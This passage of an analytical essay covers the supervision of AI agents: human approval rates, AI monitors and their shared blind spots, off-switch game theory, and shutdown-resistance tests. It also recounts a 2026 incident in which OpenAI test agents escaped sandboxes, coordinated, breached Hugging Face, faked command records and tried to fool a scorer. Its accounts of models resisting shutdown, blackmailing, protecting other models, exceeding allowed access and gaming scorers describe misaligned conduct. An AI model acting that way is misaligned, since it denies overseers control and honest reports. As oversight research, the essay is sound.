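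The formula also leaves out the damage an agent can do between checks. How long an agent runs unattended should therefore depend on the worst thing it can do, and a company that wants a longer interval has to restrict the agent first. The formula assumes that each check works, too, and checking agents separately could miss a problem that spans many of them, such as the message board.

Current practice is well short of 11 agents per person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. A growing share of its researchers ran four or more agents at once, counting sub-agents. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work between a user's messages was about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on a company study. By the formula,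 one person could supervise four such agents if each check took 15 seconds, but only one if each took 2 minutes.

### What people do when an agent asks

For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so these figures don't prove that users were careless. Finding out whether they were reading the requests required inserting a dangerous one.

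Anthropic ran this test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed them a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

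An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. A person refused just six that the automated check allowed, so adding human review of this kind would have raised the total only slightly, to 943, or 89.6%.

The test probably understates people's ability somewhat. The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, and someone who knows a project well may spot a strange command more easily. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that users could do without the requests. But the decline within sessions fits Mackworth's results, and the low overall rate fits Wolfe's. Ownership would have to make a very large difference to raise 13.6% to an acceptable rate for a safety device.

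Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the users and their work may differ between the two modes, and an AI model graded the harm.

Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. An earlier Anthropic study, as summarised by Blockchain News, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving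 each action to vetoing some. That may be a better use of their attention, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that a study concluded people give agents less freedom than the models can handle. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

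Agents still need a lot of human help. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but people remain involved. These figures mostly reflect people helping to get the work done, and an engineer who redirects an agent several times an hour because its design is clumsy may still approve a dangerous command.

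### Setting limits first and reviewing less

Supporters of human oversight can reply that these studies tested people in the wrong job. Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. People are worst at monitoring, and automation leaves them less chance to do it. Baum and colleagues therefore want supervisors to put more effort into what they do before and after a run. Before a run, a supervisor would write down rules, values, limits, and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, the supervisor would inspect what happened and revise the rules.

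The rules might let the research leader's agent decline routine invitations but require it to ask her before it mentions unpublished work or writes to a journalist. She would then make a few decisions a day instead of dozens an hour, each before the email went out.

The best evidence for this approach from AI agents comes from Anthropic's data, where users who approved 97% of individual requests rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. A plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and the user has a view on what it should contain. Some of the rejections were surely about taste rather than danger, so the figure shows that people pay attention to plans, not that they catch the hazards in them. An experiment that hid a dangerous step in a plan would settle whether they do, and it would be easy to run.

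Older research supports the same conclusion. Mackworth's volunteers kept up their performance when they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests. In 1996 Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who briefly took back a task from automation were better at catching its failures afterwards. A company could apply both findings by rotating its reviewers and having them do some of the agents' work themselves. It could also add harmless fake hazards to the requests, as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans. Reviewers would then see hazards more often, and the company could measure how many they miss.

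The choice of what to review matters as much as the reviewer's condition. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that checkpoints belong before actions that are serious and hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where people other than the user would bear the consequences. A request for confirmation that appears after a payment comes too late. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 37 clearly described how the system records its actions, but only six clearly showed where a person or rule could stop it. Companies may have checkpoints that they don't describe in public, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a product's "human oversight" comes before or after any damage. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but *Regulating AI Agents* notes that this requirement won't start until December 2027 at the earliest.

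Limits written in advance can also fail. The supervisor may forget a case, the agent may misread or ignore a rule, and the later inspection may miss the breach. Baum and colleagues list such failures themselves, and their case for the approach is philosophical rather than experimental. Their case is strongest for limits that ordinary software can enforce, such as a cap on payments, and weakest for instructions that the agent has to interpret, such as "protect the group's reputation".

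A supervisor who reviews only selected decisions also depends on whatever selects them. In Claude Code's automatic mode, an AI model checks the riskier actions, and the system prompts the user after three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, have been blocked. When Anthropic tried an early version on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the check let 17% through. Even an alert user would not have been prompted about those actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

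## Using AI systems to oversee AI systems

An AI monitor can check an agent's actions as fast as the agent proposes them, and a company that runs more agents can run more monitors. Monitors also don't tire, and in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the automated check's block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. But a monitor is also an AI system with its own faults, so a company that relies on one needs to know how often it fails and whether anything else will catch what it misses.

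### Fast filters, slower reviewers and people

Companies can afford to check every action if the first check is cheap and only suspicious actions go on to a more expensive one. Claude Code's automatic mode works like this:

1. Ordinary software lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder.
2. A model gives a one-word verdict on every other action, with instructions to block if in doubt.
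3. If the verdict is to block, the model looks at the action again and reasons step by step before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. A person takes over after repeated blocks.

The check also runs when an agent hands work to a sub-agent. The sub-agent receives the agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so a monitor with access only to the sub-agent's work couldn't determine whether the user had asked for that work.

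In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the slower review cut that to 0.4%. If 1,200 agents each submitted 100 harmless actions an hour, and a person needed two minutes to deal with each false alarm, the fast filter alone would keep 340 people busy, and the two stages together would need 16.

The slower review also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17%, although that comparison rests on only 52 cases. The review checks only actions that the filter flagged, so it can add misses but can't catch any that the filter made. Across Anthropic's published tests, the full check caught between 83% and 94% of dangerous actions. Adding a layer that can block actions by itself reduces misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of hazards, independently of each other, 1% get through when either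 monitor can block and 19% when both have to agree to block.

Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm human reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. If another 100 actions were dangerous and the monitor caught 90 of them, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as alarms accumulate, and finds that beyond some point, sending the reviewer more cases lets more dangerous actions through. That result follows from the assumption about tiredness, but Anthropic's testers did get worse over long sessions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also describes a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues in which escalating selected cases to humans improved detection by about 15% over blanket human oversight at the same rate of false alarms.

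### Overseeing a more capable system

The best agents may be more capable than any monitor their developers trust. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much this matters. They had language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

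P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>O</sub>)/400</sup>)

Here *E*<sub>O</sub> is the overseer's rating and *E*<sub>A</sub> is its opponent's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance of winning, and a rating 400 points lower gives it 9%.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They modelled skill in each role as flat until general ability reaches some minimum, then rising in a straight line until the AI plays as well as the game allows. The slope can differ between roles, so a gap of 400 points in general ability may mean a larger or smaller gap in the game.

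| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success when 400 points behind in general ability | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find the hidden opponent among them | 13.5% | Both roles improve, overseers faster |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters don't |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that a model has put in a program | 10.0% | Both roles improve, attackers faster |
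| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | Overseers improve, escapers barely change |

The figure for Debate is barely better than a coin toss. All four figures are extrapolated from lines fitted to models available by early 2025, so they are a poor guide to how well any current monitor works. The result for code also needs care because more capable attackers wrote more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to detect.

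A good method can make up for some of the difference in ability between an overseer and a stronger agent. Zhou and colleagues' system asks a model small factual questions and leaves the logic to a solver. They report that a judge with 7 billion parameters detected deception by agents ten times its size with over 90% accuracy, though other AI models supplied the reference answers. Kale and colleagues also found that structured monitoring let weaker models oversee stronger agents.

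### A chain of small steps

Developers could also divide a large capability gap into smaller ones. A trusted model would vet a slightly more capable model, which would then vet the next, until the chain reached the system they wanted to use. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Engels and colleagues' formulas show when this helps. Suppose that the final system is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. The outcome depends on how well an overseer does against a system of equal general ability:

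| Steps | Overseer 800 points ahead at equal ability | Overseer level at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 72% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 86% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 77% | Almost zero |

If the task favours the overseer, a chain of a few small steps is far better than one large step, though beyond six steps the added risk of failure outweighs the benefit. If it doesn't, the overseer will probably fail at each added step. Developers should therefore look for ways of checking that make the overseer's task easier before they build long chains.

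The calculation assumes that a model that passes its check will oversee the next step honestly. It also treats the steps as independent, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in real oversight an error at one step may affect later ones.

### Who oversees the overseer?

Gumbau Mezquita argues in three steps that layers of AI supervisors cannot unconditionally certify safety, however many there are.

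1. A supervisor that can examine only part of a general system's behaviour may miss a violation in the rest. An adequate supervisor must therefore be as general as the system it supervises.
2. If that supervisor also rewrites itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will go on supervising correctly. This follows from his earlier theorem about self-modification, which rests on Rice's theorem.
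3. A further supervisor could check the first, but the same question then applies to the new one. Nobody has certified whatever is at the top.

The second step doesn't follow from the first alone, because a system can be general without rewriting itself. A developer can freeze a supervisor's code and weights and replace them only after testing. Like his other results, the theorem rules out a general method but not a proof about a particular supervisor.

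The top layer of oversight can also be a spending limit, or a person who can cut the agent's network access, instead of another AI system. Neither can certify everything the agent does, but either can limit the damage when the AI supervisors fail.

The regress is still a practical problem because nobody can currently prove that a large neural network will supervise reliably, even if its weights never change. Confidence in such a supervisor has to come from measuring how often it fails.

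### Settling for a low failure rate

Engineers don't usually demand certainty. Engels and colleagues cite US safety targets of less than one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. A company could set a similar target for its AI overseers without addressing the question of certificates.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that repeated testing at, say, 99.9% confidence replaces an impossibility with "a silent reliability risk", because a system may fail in cases just outside those tested. But he accepts that whether a particular system fails is an empirical question. That is enough for the engineers' case in principle, though they still have to collect the evidence.

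To be 95% confident that an AI overseer misses fewer than one hazard in 10,000, a company has to see it catch about 30,000 in a row, and those hazards must resemble the ones that will arise in use. Every new agent or monitor could change the miss rate, so the company would have to test again.

Small risks of losing control also add up over time. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to 50%. If oversight had a 1% chance each month of failing irreversibly, the half-life would be 69 months, or less than six years. At 0.1% a month, it would be about 58 years.

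Today's monitors miss far more than one hazard in 10,000, but a company might hope to reach that rate by combining them. Four monitors that each miss 10% of hazards would together miss one in 10,000 if they failed independently and any one of them could block an action.

### Monitors that miss the same hazards

Two monitors that each miss 10% of hazards jointly miss 1% if their failures are independent. If they have exactly the same blind spots, they jointly miss 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the monitors' miss rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

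joint miss rate = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

With both rates at 10%, this is 1% plus 9% times ρ:

| Correlation between misses | Hazards missed by both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.26 | 33 |
| 0.36 | 42 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 |

The two middle values come from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 models on true-or-false claims. Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If monitors of agents behave similarly, a second monitor would catch about two-thirds of the first one's misses, compared with nine-tenths if the two monitors' misses were independent.

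Choosing a monitor from another family seems to help little. By the same method, pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. A second method reversed the order, with 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family. The models' individual accuracy mattered more. In the example above, replacing one monitor with another from the same family that misses only 5% would cut joint misses from 42 to 29 per 1,000, a bigger gain than switching families.

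Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicted fewer than one. With *k* judges and an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

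independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. Many of the items were ones on which people disagree, so clearer cases might give better results. Still, when a company's monitors all approve an action, their agreement is much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

As models improve, they may become less able to catch each other's mistakes, because their mistakes become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this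 Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

People and AI monitors may share fewer blind spots. In Anthropic's test of 1,053 dangerous commands, the human reviewers and the AI check both missed 110, close to the 100 or so expected if their misses were independent. The reviewers added almost nothing because they missed 86% of the commands, not because they tended to miss the same ones as the AI check. More attentive reviewers could therefore be a valuable second layer of oversight.

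### Testing whether overseers fail independently

The most direct way to test whether monitors fail independently is to show them all the same known hazards and count how many they all miss. If two monitors each miss 10% of 1,000 hazards, they should both miss about 10 of the same hazards if their failures are independent, and about 33 if the correlation is 0.26. A set of 52 hazards, as in Anthropic's test on real cases, would be too small to distinguish these possibilities, because the expected numbers of joint misses are 0.5 and 1.7.

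A company that finds too many joint misses also needs to know what causes them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested three copies of the same model and found that all three were wrong together between 3.5 and 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Most of the excess came from cases that were hard for every model, and using different models would remove only the rest. But when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, none of 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as high as the real one, so difficulty alone couldn't explain the correlation.

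The two results are probably compatible, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a case that is easy for people can still be hard for every current model. For such cases, a company would do better to add a person or a fixed rule than another model.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that developers should measure the errors monitors share on outputs that the overseen system can produce after optimisation, rather than assume the monitors are independent because their models or providers have different names. Monitors that fail independently on a standard test set could still share a weakness that an agent finds when its training rewards it for passing their checks.

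Once the monitors are in use, nobody has the correct answers to check them against, and an error that they all share produces no disagreement to investigate. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. They ask each model separately about two contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. But the test misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it can't prove that monitors have no blind spots in common.

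Designers can make independence more likely by giving overseers different evidence. Anthropic's check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A second monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could catch a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action. The company would still have to measure whether the two miss different hazards, and repeat the measurement with each new model, because there is evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

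## When the controlled system works against its controls

An AI agent may have both a reason to avoid correction and the skill to disable whatever corrects it. A reactor, by contrast, has no motive to keep its control rods out of the core. Traders do try to get ahead of a trading halt, as they did in China in 2016, but they can't switch off the exchange's software.

An AI system may resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because almost any task is harder to finish after being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their own shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. One condition is that the agent cares only about what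 follows from the button's state, and not about whether it has tampered with the button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this leaves out the effect of being asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something foul it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent asked to stop learns that somebody thinks something is wrong, and if it cares about what people want, that may be reason enough to comply.

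Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that every goal consistent with a model's training is equally likely to guide it in unfamiliar situations. Under that assumption, most of the possible goals favour staying switched on. Thorstad replies that models generalise from what they have learned, so a model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. He is probably right to reject the assumption, but his reply relies on training having taught the model not to resist shutdown.

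### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent gains by leaving its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot has the same goals as its owner but is unsure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the owner to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and only the owner knows which. The robot's choices have these expected values:

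- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4;
- switching itself off: 0;
- waiting for an owner who vetoes only bad actions: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Waiting gains the robot 4, which equals the expected loss the veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a rational owner's veto never leaves such a robot worse off, and makes it strictly better off whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

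Real owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one-third. If the owner errs more often than that, the robot has a reason to bypass the switch for the owner's own good.

An overseer who misses most bad actions does little to protect anyone, but the robot has little reason to bypass them unless they also stop too many good actions. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. A veto that catches only 14% of bad actions still saves 0.14 × 4 = 0.56 on average, so the robot would do better by waiting for the overseer's decision as long as they wrongly stopped fewer than 7% of good actions.

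The robot's confidence matters more. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 if the owner never errs, so acting becomes the better choice once the owner errs more than about 2% of the time. Acting without waiting is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, where the toddler should not have an off switch. But a wrongly confident robot will reason the same way. Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely unsure, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose.

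### Objections to the game

The game has no penalty for waiting. In the first example, a penalty above 4 would make acting at once the better choice, and for the confident robot a penalty of 0.2 would be enough. An agent that works much faster than its overseer would incur a delay penalty with every request.

The owner also knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that an AI assistant can do better by sometimes bypassing even a perfectly rational human. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

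| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses the person's veto half the time, even though both want the same thing.

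Always asking would be optimal again if the assistant could tell the person everything it knew. Sharing one fact about some code is easy, but sharing everything it has read in a million lines of logs is much harder, because the person takes in only a few tens of bits per second. Giving the human more information or allowing limited communication is only a partial remedy, and Garber and colleagues show that either can sometimes make the AI defer less.

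Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that the human's decision would reveal what people really prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out that if the robot had another way to learn its owner's wishes, it might disable the switch, learn them, and then decide.

A larger gap is the game's assumption that the robot's only aim is to serve its owner. The game shows how such a robot would behave, but not how to train one. A model that has learned a different goal may gain nothing from the owner's veto.

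Another approach tries to make agents indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained small agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button lengthened the game. Ordinary agents learned to press it and collect more coins. The specially trained ones chose at random between short and long games and collected as much as they could in either. This removes a motive to resist shutdown, but Thorstad objects that it also loses useful work, since a longer run is often better for the user too.

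### Models that resist shutdown in tests

Language models aren't built as players of these games, so researchers have tested how they behave. In the largest experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

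An instruction to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Also telling the model to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. When the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version of the prompt:

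| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures, because the DeepMind team counted any delay as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early. The model always complied when the shutdown request came after it had finished the maths. In its written reasoning, it often treated the warning as part of the puzzle. The DeepMind team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

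Critics who replied to the team's post didn't think this made the result harmless. If a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt its task, it is following the same logic as Russell's joke about coffee, and a prompt that forbids one form of resistance won't forbid the others. A defender of the DeepMind analysis answered that if developers can set a model's priorities in plain language, the worst long-term goals become much easier to avoid.

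The cause matters mainly because it determines the remedy. Confused instructions need clearer wording, while a goal that persists across tasks probably needs different training. Either cause can leave an agent running when someone tries to stop it. Observing no failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or three or four agents in a group of 1,200.

Ambiguity explains the results of another experiment less well. Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. One of the critics quotes Anthropic's finding that most of the models still blackmailed him when they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared the old model's priorities. Anthropic was unsure how much of this came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning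 or suspicion of the set-up.

Models may also protect one another. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models tasks that would lead to another model being shut down. All seven acted to preserve the other model, and their tactics included deceiving the user, disabling the shutdown and copying the model's weights. A company that uses AI monitors would need to know whether a monitor that honestly reports its own errors will also report a fault that gets another model shut down.

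Thorstad is right that none of these tests involved a catastrophe and that one task is weak evidence for a general tendency. The test situations are also artificial, and the models often identify them as likely tests. In the events of July 2026, however, the agents attacked real computers.

### How OpenAI lost control of a test

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared package server. Most of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. About 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

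OpenAI's technical report on the incident and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) give most of the sequence of events. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a first stray file to the package server |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there asking others for help |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden access |
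| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the test needn't stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic crashes the server; staff discover the takeover and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract confidential data from the AI platform Hugging Face |
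| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports odd activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face breach |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |

The agents had been back on the internet for more than 76 hours when Hugging Face first lost data. On 19 July, staff took five and a half hours to get from an alert to the first stop. A response that slow would still have prevented the breach if it had begun at any time in the first 70 hours. Seventy hours was a long time by the standards of the earlier calculation, but OpenAI did not respond in time because nobody recognised the hazard soon enough.

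Later stages left people less time to respond. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers within 13 hours of first running commands on one of its machines. Over five and a half hours on 19 July, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems.

### Why the agents joined in

According to METR, agents usually began looking for a way to cheat after receiving an impossible task. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how ExploitGym scored their work so that they could fool the scorer.

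The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They carried out the attack because they believed a scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and passed.

Together, the agents were more capable than their individual abilities would suggest. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined the attack, although many recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* reports that one agent refused because it judged the activity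 malicious.

Agents also tampered with evidence. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of commands, all apparently small trials. The agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, and OpenAI reports little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. But investigators can't fully trust records that agents can falsify.

METR's investigators had only six days on site, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says it mentioned every redaction that was important to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for most of the reading. They found that it sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view and described malicious acts too favorably. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

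### Missing, unused and broken safeguards

Several of OpenAI's usual safeguards weren't in place:

| Safeguard | Its state in July |
|---|---|
| Filters against dangerous cyber activity | Switched off to measure the models' full ability |
| The instructions and harness used in products | Not used in these tests |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Not used in these tests |
| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning | Focused on internal coding, not research runs |
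| Sandboxes and network limits | In place, but agents broke through |
| Security alerts | One worked on 27 June, and staff let the test continue |
| A company-wide tool for halting tests | Not yet built |

OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters, since a test with them on would have measured the filters as well as the model. Removing them made the remaining barriers more important, and those barriers depended on one another. The package server was supposed to reduce the agents' contact with the outside world, but the agents used it both to make contact with one another and to get out. After staff fixed the flaws they had found, the agents got out again by other means in less than two days.

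OpenAI later tried some of the unused safeguards. In preliminary experiments, models running with its usual coding harness and instructions attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often as before. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. The company ran these tests itself, after it had learned what to look for. A single agent was enough to start the message board, and even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven attackers out of 700.

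The response to the 27 June alert is harder to excuse. Staff knew agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't learn how significant this was. OpenAI's report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". As at Knight Capital, no mechanism linked the warning to an automatic stop.

OpenAI found that some training tasks had rewarded the research model for solutions that relied on breaking out of its intended environment. The model's probing for ways out became more common during part of its training. OpenAI had therefore unintentionally taught the model to look for weaknesses in the containment that the company was relying on.

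### Thirty minutes to alert, thirty to decide

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and testing of its leading models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. Monitoring on this scale reportedly needs about 20% extra computing.

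The most important change is probably the new rule that a serious alarm that staff can't explain is enough to stop the work, as it is in a reactor. In June, the test went on because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

An hour is still a long time for a fast agent. In the earlier example, a 60-minute response was too slow if harm doubled in less than about six minutes. Unlike a nuclear plant, which has a grace period, an AI agent may keep working while people discuss the alarm, so the sandbox has to contain the agent for the whole hour.

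The monitors also depend on agents writing down what they intend. In July the agents did so freely. METR found that they tried to falsify records of their actions but didn't try to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because they didn't expect the scorer to see it. A model that learned to expect its reasoning to be read might write less openly, so companies also need monitors that check actions.

### The incident and the case for impossibility

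Aguirre and others who expect people to lose control can cite these events as support. The agents exploited flaws that the makers of the package server didn't know about, and cooperated in a way that OpenAI hadn't planned for. In Ashby's terms, they kept adding rows to the table. Pursuing a better score was enough to lead them to do this, without any ambition to escape or gain power.

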